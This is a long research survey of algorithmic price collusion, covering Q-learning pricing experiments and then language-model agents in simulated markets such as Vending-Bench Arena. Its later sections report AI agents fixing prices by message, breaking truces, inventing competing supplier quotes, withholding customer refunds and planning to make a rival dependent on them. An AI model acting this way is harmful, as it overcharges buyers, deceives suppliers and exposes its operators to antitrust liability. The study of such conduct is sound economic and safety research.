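The program charges a random price with probability ε, because if it always charged the price it currently rates best, it would never discover that it had underrated another one. This probability shrinks over time as ε = e^(−βt). With β = 4 × 10⁻⁶, about two thirds of prices are still random after 100,000 periods, and fewer than 2 per cent after a million. A single Q-learner in an unchanging environment will find the best strategy under fairly general conditions. Two Q-learners have no such guarantee, because each is part of the other's environment and keeps changing its strategy.

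### Two sellers and fifteen prices

In the market that Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues built, the products differ slightly, so the cheaper seller gets more of the buyers but not all of them. With two firms at their baseline settings, firm 1 sells

$$q_1 = \frac{e^{4(2-p_1)}}{e^{4(2-p_1)} + e^{4(2-p_2)} + 1}$$

The 1 in the denominator stands for buyers who purchase nothing. Each unit costs 1 to make, which makes the one-shot equilibrium price about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. The programs choose among 15 evenly spaced prices, from just below the equilibrium price to just above the monopoly price, and remember only the two prices of the previous period. That makes 15 × 15 = 225 states and, with 15 possible prices in each state, 3,375 cells.

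Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of α and β. They counted a session as settled once neither program's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 periods, which took 850,000 periods on average in the middle of the range they tested. Across 10,000 combinations, the profit index lay between 0.70 and 0.90. It was 0.85 for the α and β used above, the combination they examined most closely. In 28 per cent of sessions with that combination, both programs charged the same constant price. In 37 per cent they charged different constant prices, and in the rest they went round a cycle, usually of two periods. In about half of the sessions, each program was playing the best possible response to the other, and the average shortfall was only 0.2 per cent of profit.

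If threats sustain these prices, programs that ignore the future or cannot remember a deviation should compete, and they nearly do. When Calvano and colleagues lowered δ to 0.35, the index fell to 0.16, close to the 0.12 that two sellers would get by rounding the competitive price up to the next price on the list. Programs without memory also made only modest gains. But the index rose slightly at still lower values of δ, which doesn't fit this explanation. Calvano and colleagues attribute the rise to a side effect of δ on the speed of learning.

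The index fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four. Part of this decline reflects poorer learning, because the table grows to about 50,000 cells with three firms and more than 750,000 with four, while the amount of exploration stays the same. With more exploration, the index for three firms rose to about 0.75. In older laboratory experiments with people, three sellers rarely colluded and four almost never did, though in some later experiments groups of that size did about as well as the programs.

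### After a forced price cut

Once the programs had settled, the experimenters made one of them charge whatever price would earn the most immediately for a single period, then let it return to its own strategy.

Suppose both algorithms had been charging 1.78, one of the more common outcomes, and one then cuts its price. By the demand formula, the deviator's best cut is to roughly 1.60, which raises its profit from 0.323 to about 0.355. In the next period its rival drops to about 1.54, a cut of some 13 per cent. The deviator, now free to choose, doesn't go back to 1.78 either. On average it prices just above its rival, so both earn around 0.25, and the deviator loses more in this one period than it gained from the cut. Prices then climb back step by step, in most cases within five to seven periods, and buyers pay less only until then. Over the whole episode the deviator loses 3 to 4 per cent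 of its discounted profits, and the cut is unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases.

When the forced price cut was small, both programs set prices below the cut price in the following period before recovering. This is consistent with punishment and hard to explain as a stable system simply returning to its resting point after a disturbance. Settings with harsher punishments also tended to have higher profits, with a correlation of 0.76.

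The programs that Calvano and colleagues studied never learned a grim trigger, a strategy that responds to a single low price with permanent punishment. While the programs are still experimenting, one of them will sooner or later charge a low price at random, and a pair using a grim trigger would then be stuck in a price war. In 92 per cent of sessions, the programs returned to their usual prices from all 225 possible states.

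### When programs see only the market price

Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring*, repeated the experiment in a version of Green and Porter's market. Two programs each choose to produce between 70 and 105 units. The price is a demand level minus total output, and the demand level is 290 or 310 with equal probability. Each firm would produce 100 units under competition and 75 if the two maximized their joint profit. A firm that produces 75 units and sees a price of 140 can't tell whether demand was low and its rival also produced 75, or demand was high and its rival produced 95.

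The profit index still reached 0.76. Price wars between the programs faded over several periods, even though the programs set their output using only last period's price. That restriction should make a Green and Porter price war impossible to end, because high output keeps the price low and the low price calls for high output again. On average, the programs did produce more after a lower price, but the increase was small enough for the price to recover a little, which made the next response milder. Randomly low demand set off the same sequence, so price wars occurred even when neither program had deviated, as Green and Porter predicted for rational firms.

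Calzolari and colleagues ran comparison markets with either poor monitoring or random demand, but not both, to separate their effects. Poor monitoring alone lowered the index by about 0.09, or by about 0.17 when demand varied between 250 and 350. The index was 0.73 with three firms and 0.67 with four.

### Learning that raises prices without a threat

Waltman and Kaymak's short-sighted programs restricted output in 2008 without any memory of past moves, which suggested that learning alone can raise prices. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) compared programs that learn only from the price they charged with programs that also work out what every other price would have earned. In a simple market, the first kind could end up near the monopoly price, while the second could price competitively. In the working-paper version, *Artificial Intelligence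 and Pricing*, the same result appeared even when the programs put no weight on future profits, so the threat of retaliation can't explain it.

An example with two sellers shows how it can come about. The good costs 4, there are 60 buyers, and each seller can charge 10 or 8. If both charge 10, each earns 180, and if both charge 8, each earns 120. A seller who charges 8 while its rival charges 10 earns 240, and the rival earns nothing. Each seller's pricing program keeps two numbers, its estimates of what 10 and 8 earn. Suppose both programs are charging 8 and their estimates for 10 are still 150 from earlier. Their estimates for 8 fall towards 120. When these drop below 150, both programs switch to 10 at about the same moment, earn 180, and raise their estimates for 10. A random trial of 8 now earns 240, but with α = 0.15 it raises the estimate for 8 only to about 164, so the program returns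 to 10. It takes several trials close together to make one program keep charging 8. Its rival soon does the same, and the cycle starts again.

A program that also calculated what the other price would have earned would find 8 better in every single round and would charge 8.

Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza call this mechanism spontaneous coupling in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022). According to *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023), they proved that phases of cooperation and defection alternate in this way at moderate rates of random experimentation. The programs in the example never use each other's prices, so hiding those prices would have no effect.

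In *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious*, Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues (2021) replied that the programs Asker and colleagues used explore mechanically, whereas their own explore at random. A program can be made to explore mechanically by filling its table with starting values that are far too high. Whatever price it charges then earns less than the table predicted, so the program lowers the value for that price and tries another. They maintain that with random exploration, programs that learn only from the prices they themselves charge do learn to punish.

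The forced price cuts partly support the view that punishment keeps prices high. Coupled programs without memory could respond to a rival's cut only as their estimates slowly shifted, but in the pricing game the rival responds in the very next period. Still, the programs may punish cuts even if something else keeps prices high. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) derives conditions under which Q-learners hold high prices without punishment, and others under which they behave like grim-trigger strategies. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026), an audit of such programs, confirms that the one-period cut is unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs, but finds that the best possible deviation would gain 17.5 per cent on average.

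### High prices against a seller that never reacts

Aaron Roth, Natalie Collina, Eshwar Ram Arunachaleswaran and two colleagues proved that allowing only pricing programs that can't make threats might not bring prices down, according to Quanta Magazine. Their result concerns regret, the extra profit a seller could have made by charging one fixed price throughout, given what its rival did. In the long run, a no-swap-regret program could not have gained by charging one fixed price or by replacing every use of one price with another. Jason Hartline and two graduate students showed in 2024 that two such programs always end up at competitive prices when they face each other.

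In the new result, only one seller uses a learning algorithm. The other draws its price at random each round from a fixed distribution, regardless of what its rival does. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) uses a distribution from auction theory that makes the mechanism easy to follow.

In a simple example, a good costs nothing to make, and a buyer who will pay up to 1 chooses the cheaper of two sellers. The unreactive seller sets its price at random so that it is above p with probability c/p, for any p from c up to just below 1. A rival that charges p wins with that probability, so it earns p × c/p = c on average at every price in the range. A tiny adjustment to the probabilities then makes a price just under 1 the most profitable, and the learning program settles there. The unreactive seller makes its money in the rounds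 when its random price is lower, and earns c × ln(1/c) per round on average. This is largest when c = 1/e, or about 0.37, where each seller earns about 0.37 per round and the buyer pays about 0.74.

Neither seller has a reason to change. The learning program already does as well as possible against an opponent that never reacts, and it would adapt to anything else its opponent tried. Many other choices of probabilities also lead to high prices. A forced-deviation test would detect no punishment from the unreactive seller, because that seller does not respond to what its opponent does.

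Hartline objects that this isn't collusion, which in his view requires two participants, either of whom could refuse. He is right under the usual definition of tacit collusion, but the buyer still pays 0.74 for something that costs nothing to make. Partly for this reason, some researchers define algorithmic collusion by its outcome. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), for example, applies the term to any price above the competitive level.

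### Trading programs

Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found both kinds of explanation in simulated trading programs. These programs have private information about an asset and earn more if they all trade on it cautiously, because aggressive trading moves the price and reveals the information. One mechanism is a price trigger like Green and Porter's, in which a price movement that suggests somebody has traded too aggressively leads the rest to trade aggressively for a while. The other is a learning bias. When an aggressive trade loses money through bad luck, the program lowers its estimate of that trade's value, stops making it, and never learns that it would have been profitable on average. If all the programs share this bias, they all trade cautiously without any threat of punishment.

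Dou and Goldstein have since studied AI systems that plan. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) reports their finding that informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy after a price rises and sell after it falls. This would harm other investors rather than customers.

### Human sellers among AI sellers

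Few real markets consist of software alone. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan model N sellers of an identical good that costs nothing to make and sells for at most 1. All the sellers start with AI agents whose strategies form an equilibrium of the repeated game. One owner then goes back to setting prices by hand. The model represents this owner by a no-regret strategy, assuming that people roughly do what has been profitable in the past. Collina and colleagues call the switch a defection, though the owner breaks no rule and buyers benefit.

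If the AI sellers use the grim trigger, the human soon undercuts and the price collapses to 0. A milder threat keeps the price higher. When all N sellers charge 1, each earns 1/N. Sellers can therefore deter undercutting by threatening to cut the price to 1/N, since even a deviator who won the whole market at that price would earn no more than before. With this threat, the price stays near 1/N after the human arrives. With the best-designed threats it can reach (1 + ln N)/N, which is 0.85 for two sellers, 0.33 for ten and 0.06 for a hundred. Collina and colleagues prove that no equilibrium can raise the price above this by more than a constant factor, provided that the human's AI agent had been earning no more than the median profit.

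The proof uses the same c/p as before. A seller in the lower half of the profit ranking earns less than 2/N, and in equilibrium it can't earn more by switching to another strategy, including a no-regret one. If a no-regret seller earns only c, its rivals' lowest price can be above p at most a fraction c/p of the time. Otherwise it would have earned more by charging p throughout, and so would have regret. With many sellers c is small, so most of the time at least one seller must be charging a low price.

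The ceiling falls faster when several humans set prices by hand, and it holds whatever the AI sellers do. With M humans, the ceiling is M/e^(M−1), which is 0.74 for two, 0.41 for three and 0.09 for five.

The price can still stay near 1 in some equilibria if the human replaces the most profitable seller. It can also stay there, however many sellers there are, if the AI agents know which seller is human and choose new strategies in response. They then no longer have to carry out threats designed to keep a deviator's profit low. So the claim that one human is enough to break the collusion depends on the AI agents not adapting to the human's arrival, which seems a doubtful assumption for capable agents. Collina and colleagues cite laboratory results that are broadly consistent with the model. In two studies, prices rose with the share of sellers using AI, and in a third, mixed markets could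 have lower prices than all-human ones.

### From simulated to real markets

The 850,000 periods that Calvano and colleagues' programs needed to settle would take about 19 months at one price change per minute, and more than 2,300 years at one per day. A firm might not have to wait that long, because profits start to rise well before the programs settle, and it could train its program in a simulation first. But what a program learns with one opponent transfers poorly to another. When the experimenters gave trained programs new opponents, the profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. It recovered almost to its old level in less than a tenth of the original time, though that can still mean tens of thousands of periods.

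Demand, costs and the set of competitors usually stay fixed during a simulation. When Calvano and colleagues let one firm enter and leave at random, staying for 1,000 or 10,000 periods on average, the index dropped below 0.60. Punishments became mild, and deviating was profitable in a sizeable fraction of cases. They did not test lasting changes in one firm's costs. Rivals would then not know whether a lower price was an attempt to undercut them or a result of cheaper supplies.

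The sellers in the main experiments also run the same algorithm with the same settings, which may help them coordinate. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review, finds little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in commercial pricing. It also cites work in which Q-learners that kept experimenting often enough did not collude. Firms seldom disclose how their pricing software works. Where margins have risen after its adoption, as at German petrol stations, outsiders therefore can't readily check whether the programs learned to punish, stopped learning too early, or did something else.

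## Market experiments with language-model agents

Researchers have put language-model agents in the same kind of simulated market as the Q-learning programs, usually for a few hundred periods. In some experiments the sellers see only one another's prices. In others they can also send messages, and their collusion quickly becomes explicit.

### Two sellers and two prompts

Fish and colleagues put pairs of GPT-4 agents in the two-seller market of Calvano and colleagues, where the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. The agents received either a profit prompt or a sales prompt, neither of which asked them to collude. Both prompts made long-run profit the top priority and encouraged the agents to explore many pricing strategies. The profit prompt also told them not to do anything that undermines profitability. The sales prompt allowed risky or aggressive experiments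 and noted that pricing below the competitor usually sells more units.

The experimenters ran each prompt 21 times for 300 periods and averaged the results over the last 50 periods. With the sales prompt, the average price was 1.69, about halfway from the competitive price to the monopoly price, and the profit index works out to 0.55. With the profit prompt, prices were higher, sometimes above the monopoly level, and the two firms' combined profit was close to the maximum. The remark about selling more units gave the agents no new information, since agents with the profit prompt consistently said yes when asked whether a lower price sells more.

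Prices also stayed above the competitive level when demand was random, when one firm had a better product, and when the two sellers had different prompts. In that last case, the agent with the profit prompt charged more than its rival and earned less.

These runs date from late 2023 and early 2024. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the profit-prompt runs with GPT-5.2, then about two months old. The average price was 1.79, and the average profit was 27.2 per firm. Competition yields 22.3 and monopoly 33.8, so the profit index was only 0.43. By the demand formula, two sellers who both charged 1.79 throughout would have earned about 32.5 each, so prices must have differed widely, either between the two sellers or between runs.

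A merchant worried about collusion can't settle the question by asking the model. In October 2024, Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, whether using it to set prices would lead them to collude with other sellers. It replied that it would not, and that collusion is illegal in many places.

### What the agents write about price wars

The agents wrote down their plans every period, and Fish and colleagues searched the resulting 88,419 sentences for motives. Only 239 mention a price war. Of those, 221 are closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one, and about 60 per cent of the 221 come from agents given the profit prompt.

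An agent's stated reasons may not affect the price it sets, so the experimenters tested whether they do. They reset a finished run to an early period, replaced one agent's notes with a single sentence about avoiding price wars, and let the agent set its price again. Over 3,024 trials, prices rose by 0.039 on average. Sentences about undercutting, inserted the same way, lowered prices by 0.038. Both treatments deleted the agent's earlier notes, so the deletion can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

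This is good evidence that the written plans affect the price. The effect is small compared with the 0.22 by which agents with the sales prompt exceeded the competitive price, but the intervention was also small, just one sentence in one period. The effect was larger for agents with the sales prompt (0.058) than for those with the profit prompt (0.020). Fish and colleagues take this difference to mean that the profit prompt already inclines agents to avoid price wars, even when they don't mention them.

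They also tried to make the agents less patient by adding to the sales prompt that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. The average price barely changed, from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents wrote about price wars more often than before. Perhaps mentioning the future at all made the agents think about it. The instruction was also weak, because a seller with a discount factor of 0.95 also prefers earlier profit and is still easily patient enough to collude.

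### Unequal patience and unequal data

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) gave their agents a numerical discount factor, δ. They began with the trigger condition δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − P), where D, C and P are the profits from deviating, colluding and being punished. Their proposition on patience states that both sellers must meet this condition. In their model the threshold also rises with the price the sellers are aiming for, so a moderately patient pair might sustain a modest price but not the monopoly price.

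Their other proposition concerns data. If a seller's rival notices a deviation only with probability ρ, the seller's condition becomes

$$\delta \ge \frac{D-C}{D-C+\rho\,(C-P)}$$

With the profits from the earlier example (D = 180, C = 120, P = 60), the threshold is 0.5 if the rival notices every deviation, 0.67 if it notices half of them and 0.8 if it notices a quarter. A seller with poor data therefore has more trouble keeping its rival from deviating, because it is less likely to notice when the rival does.

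Keppo and colleagues used an openly available DeepSeek reasoning model in the same two-seller market. The prompt included the discount factor. Each condition had ten runs, and a run ended when the prices stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods. Two patient sellers (δ = 0.95) settled at an average price of 1.80, and their notes included the phrase "avoiding a potential price war". Two short-sighted sellers (δ = 0) settled at the competitive price of 1.47. When a patient seller faced a short-sighted one, the average was 1.62. In the run the paper shows in detail, the patient seller held about 1.65 and the short-sighted one about 1.60. When both sellers were patient but only one could see its rival's past prices, the average was 1.58.

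The results point in the direction the propositions predict, but the proposition on patience also predicts a specific price, which the unequal pair did not match. A seller with δ = 0 fails the condition at every price above 1.47, so the pair should have ended up at 1.47. Instead, it kept a little under half of the increase that two patient sellers achieved. Against a rival charging 1.65, the most profitable price for the current period is about 1.55. The short-sighted seller charged 1.60, which reduced its profit by less than 1 per cent, and an agent that doesn't know the demand formula could easily miss a difference that small. The price may have stayed up because the short-sighted agent was imprecise, which the theory doesn't account for.

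Keppo and colleagues also report that adding sellers breaks up collusion. They put the price 11 per cent above the competitive level for four sellers and 3 per cent above it for five. But they measure every market against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, and the competitive price falls as sellers are added. Using the demand formula to calculate a separate benchmark for each number of sellers gives larger markups.

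| Patient sellers | Price reached | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Position between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 0.26 |

Three sellers reached the monopoly price exactly. Collusion weakened with four and five sellers but did not disappear. With five, prices never settled, but even the lowest was about 15 per cent above the competitive price.

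A patient agent and a Q-learner never settled on a stable price, and their prices stayed closer to the competitive level. When a larger version of the language model faced a smaller one, the larger model led, the smaller one followed, and the price reached 1.78. This was nearly as high as the price between models of equal size, but it took more than twice as long to reach.

### Four companies' models in one market

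Real firms may well buy their pricing tools from different vendors. Jun Yeong Lee's *Who Leads and Who Collects* studies this case with four sellers that cannot communicate. It uses the cheapest current models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum, and a shortened version of the profit prompt. Lee tested each model in a market where all four sellers used it, each pair of models in a market with two sellers on each, and all four models in a market with one seller on each. Each market had 20 runs of 200 periods. The competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

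| Sellers | Average price | Profit index | Runs that settled (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 |
| 4 Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 |
| 4 GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 14 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 2.06 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 16 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | 1.55 | −0.04 | 3 |
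| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | 1.55 | −0.11 | 2 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 |

Results varied greatly between models given the same prompt. Claude and Gemini sellers captured more than 70 per cent of the extra profit collusion could bring, and DeepSeek sellers about a quarter. The GPT sellers had a negative index, not because they competed but because, in most of their runs, prices drifted far above the monopoly level and drove customers away. Other OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, held profitable prices in Fish and colleagues' experiments. Lee used GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, with hardly any reasoning.

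Much of the rest follows from the sellers' opening prices and when they stop changing them. Gemini sellers opened at 3.00 and Claude sellers at 2.50 in all 220 cases for each model. Over the first 30 periods, the sellers undercut one another and prices fell. After that, Gemini and Claude sellers almost stopped changing their prices, so the market stayed at the level it had reached. Gemini sellers started and settled at the highest prices, and in each mixture with Gemini the profit index was above the average for the two models on their own.

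The sellers that kept the price up profited less than those that slightly undercut them. When Gemini met DeepSeek, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. By charging less, the DeepSeek sellers reached a profit index of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for the Gemini sellers. Across all pairings, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Economists see the same pattern in markets with a price leader, where firms that price just below the leader sell more and gain more from the high price. An antitrust authority looking for the firm that raised the price would therefore find one of the firms that gained least from it.

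The evidence on mixing models is weaker than the table suggests. The mixed markets averaged 0.31 and the single-model markets 0.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only the mixture with one seller on each model differed clearly from its single-model counterparts, and after correction for multiple comparisons, that difference remained clear on only one of Lee's two tests. The effect of combining Gemini with GPT changed sign between the two days of runs. Gemini's upward effect is plausible and has a visible mechanism, but it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

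Lee also let every run continue to the end. A pilot had shown that stopping early would miss late price changes, and more of them for some models than for others. Keppo and colleagues stopped early once prices were close together, so some of their settled prices might have changed again.

### When another model writes the instructions

In all these experiments, a person wrote the prompt. Firms increasingly let software improve their prompts by trial and error, and *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026) tests this on pricing agents. Two agents first play a set of markets with an empty space in their prompts for advice. Another language model then reads the full records of both sellers and writes advice that both will receive, and the cycle repeats. The advice may not name particular prices or serve as a secret channel.

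After three rounds of rewriting, the agents kept steadier prices and split the profit more evenly. Each seller's profit was closer to what it would earn under a shared monopoly (p = 0.03), and the behaviour carried over to markets that weren't used in the rewriting. The rewriting model's final advice included keeping a stable discount relative to the rival and avoiding ties.

However, the sellers' total profit did not change significantly. The agents were already charging more than the competitive price before any rewriting, and the advice mainly made the arrangement more regular. Buyers may have been no worse off, though a steadier arrangement is presumably harder for them to wait out. The experiment resembles the specific case of competitors buying from one vendor that sees all their records and tunes one product for all of them. Tian did not test rivals who each optimise their own prompt,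 and it's unclear whether they would reach an equally regular arrangement.

### An auction with a chat channel

Agents that can message each other don't have to infer a rival's intentions from its prices. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes an eight-round auction game in which language-model agents play three buyers and three sellers. Each round, the agents submit sealed bids and asks, and a matched pair trades at the midpoint, so a seller who asks 40 and a buyer who bids 64 trade at 52. The agents can also send each other public or private messages.

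Nobody asked the agents to collude or to use the messages. However, the prompt told each agent to maximise its cumulative profit and described the agent as a pure execution algorithm, with another system responsible for risk checks. That description may have made it easier for an agent to treat the law as outside its responsibility.

The agents made agreements typical of cartels. Sellers proposed minimum asks and urged one another not to undercut. They also took turns winning trades. In one game, a GPT-4o seller arranged for its partner to ask 71 while it asked 70 and won the trade, and the two swapped roles in the next round. Some sellers also made private deals with buyers ("I'll ask 70, you bid 70"). When the experimenters blocked messages between sellers, these deals were still possible, and a DeepSeek seller used one to trade below the other sellers' price floors, which worked against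 the collusion among sellers.

OpenAI's o3 read the logs and gave each agent an illegality score out of ten. The share of games with a score of at least 7 was highest for Grok 4 (75 per cent) and DeepSeek R1 (71 per cent) and lowest for GPT-4o (23 per cent) and Grok 3 Beta (19 per cent). Models that reason at length before answering mostly scored higher. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, for example, scored far above the company's V3, which had 26 per cent.

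These percentages are closer to a measure of attempted price-fixing than of successful price-fixing. A seller that kept appealing to the others to fix their asks could score 9 for the appeals alone. The judge, o3, was also one of the models it scored, at 51 per cent. The logs contain signs of both undercutting and its correction. In one game, a Claude Sonnet 4 seller complained that another seller's aggressive pricing was hurting them all and suggested a minimum of 80. It later told the others that they had pushed the clearing price from 66 to 83. The seller responded to the low price with a message, without needing to start a price war, and the higher price left buyers worse off.

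### Vending machines on the same street

Vending-Bench is a longer and messier test run by Andon Labs, an AI testing company in San Francisco. An agent starts with $500 and manages a simulated vending machine for a year. It buys stock, negotiates with suppliers, sets prices and deals with customers, and its score is the money it has at the end. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location. Andon Labs, quoted by Futurism, says this "leads to price wars and tough strategy decisions". The agents can email, trade with and pay one another. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that in the July 2026 round the agents knew their competitors were AIs but saw only human pseudonyms, so they could not tell which models they were facing.

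The instructions strongly emphasize profit and don't mention price-fixing. The headline of Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* adds the words "At All Costs". In a round reported in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its competitors into a price-fixing arrangement, according to Claude World. The price of bottled water rose to $3, and the agent wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!"

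Price collusion fell in one later model and rose in the next one tested. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still took part in price cartels, though less than earlier models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a round against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in which Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs. It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

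The July 2026 round had the clearest broken promise. All three sellers were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15 and promised that they would all sell out within days at a profit. After Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14 (Reece 2026, quoting TechCrunch). This reduced its margin from 65 cents a bottle to 64 and made it the cheapest of the three. Such an agreement helps the seller who breaks it because it keeps rivals' prices in place during the undercutting, and without it Sol could not have known which price to go below.

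Across all the runs, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. These counts are not adjusted for how many truces each agent made. Opus 5 noted at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed price floors and a division of products among the sellers.

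Sol finished the July round with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to TechFeed. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives Opus 5 the highest balance, $11,182, but TechFeed reports that figure as the model's average when it ran a machine alone. The two models that broke the most truces also finished with the most money, but this may be a coincidence, since there were only three models and much else happened in the simulated year.

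Customers gained whenever a seller broke a truce and cut its price, even by a cent. An owner might value Opus 5's broken truces as healthy competition, but the same agent also short-changed customers and deceived suppliers. It held on to customers' money, and according to TechRepublic it paid only $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs. When it negotiated with suppliers, it invented competing quotes.

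A run of Vending-Bench can involve thousands of messages, and an agent may learn from any of them that its rivals can't be trusted. This makes the test more realistic than a pricing game, but it also makes causes hard to isolate. Researchers can't rerun the year without Sol's one-cent cut and guarantee that everything else stays the same, so the Arena is more useful for finding out what agents will do than for explaining why prices ended up where they did.

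### The same game with and without messages

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a simpler pricing game that comes closer to isolating the effect of communication. Between three and eight agents sell the same good, pay the same wholesale price of 10, and aim only to maximise their own profit. When they had a private channel, they started colluding almost at once and had agreed on explicit price floors by round 3. In round 1, one agent said that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate which seller would cover which part of the market.

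When the experimenters removed every direct channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public board of listings. Anthropic counts this as collusion too. Matching prices could indicate collusion, but ordinary competition also produces them among sellers of an identical good. If the sellers had undercut one another down to 10, their prices would also have matched. Whether buyers were overcharged depends on how far above 10 the matched price was.

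Agents built on the same model may also make the same choices because they reason similarly. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of a software project the same name. Agents that choose the same name would probably also choose the same price, without any expectation about how a rival might respond. The identical opening prices of Lee's Gemini and Claude sellers are another example. Such sellers may collude more easily because they don't have to search for a common price, but the common price alone isn't evidence of collusion.

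### What the price level leaves undecided

High prices may result from the threat of retaliation or from other causes, and some of these experiments provide evidence that helps show which.

In four of Lee's 20 all-Gemini runs, the market got stuck at 3.00, which was every seller's opening price and higher than a monopolist would have charged. In their notes, the agents called this a stable cooperative equilibrium from which nobody had a reason to deviate. But each seller was earning only about 0.034 per period. By the demand formula, a seller who alone cut its price to 2.00 would have earned about 0.49, some 14 times as much. The threat of a price war could not have deterred such a cut, because each seller would have earned more, 0.08, even at the competitive price. The sellers had stopped looking for a better price and were not colluding in any useful sense.

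The more profitable markets are harder to judge. Gemini and Claude together reached a profit index of 0.92. If fear of retaliation kept prices at that level, sellers should have retaliated when someone undercut them. In the first 30 periods, both kinds of seller cut their prices after about half of all new undercuts. Later, across all of Lee's markets, Gemini sellers did so after 22 per cent and Claude sellers after 18 per cent. The sellers may have learned from the early responses not to undercut, or they may have settled into a habit.

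The two-seller runs are similarly ambiguous. Fish and colleagues estimated how strongly an agent's price followed its rival's price from the previous period. With the profit prompt, a 10-cent cut by the rival was associated with a cut of about 1 cent by the agent, part of which persisted into later periods. With the sales prompt, the response was about a fifth of a cent. They interpret this as a reward-and-punishment scheme, and the direction of the response is consistent with that. But if both sellers charge 1.78 and one drops to 1.60 for a single period, it gains about 0.032. If its rival responds at the rate estimated for the profit prompt, the seller that cut its price loses only about 0.02 over the following periods, so the cut is still profitable overall.

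That estimate averages over price changes the agents chose themselves, most of them probably small. A sudden large cut might provoke a much harsher response. The agents may also expect a harsher response than they would actually face, and this mistaken expectation can keep prices high as long as no agent tests it.

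## Public-goods, commons and promise games among language-model agents

In public-goods and commons games, cooperation benefits all the players without harming anyone else, whereas cooperation among sellers raises prices for their customers. A player who deviates in these games harms the other players. Researchers use the games to test whether one defector can lead a whole group of agents to stop cooperating.

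### A common pot and a shared lake

Suppose four players have 10 points each and can put any number of points into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and shares it equally, so each point contributed gives every player, including the contributor, half a point.

| Players who give nothing | Each contributor ends with | Each free rider ends with |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | – |
| 1 | 15 | 25 |
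| 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 |
| 4 | – | 10 |

With one free rider, the contributors each end with 15 points, more than the 10 they would have if nobody contributed. With two free riders, the contributors break even.

The larger danger is how the contributors respond. If each of them gives what the other three players gave on average in the previous round, one permanent free rider brings their contributions down from 10 points each to 6.7, 4.4, 3.0 and then 2.0, even though nobody is trying to punish anyone. Human conditional cooperators in laboratory experiments behave somewhat like this.

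In a shared-resource game, damage from overuse carries over from one round to the next. Suppose five fishers share a lake that holds 100 tonnes of fish, and the fish they leave double by the next month, up to a limit of 100 tonnes. If each fisher takes 10 tonnes a month, the lake refills every time. If one takes 30, 30 tonnes remain and double to 60, and the same catches in the second month would empty the lake. The other four could have kept the lake full by taking 5 tonnes each from the first month on, but the greedy fisher would have profited from their restraint.

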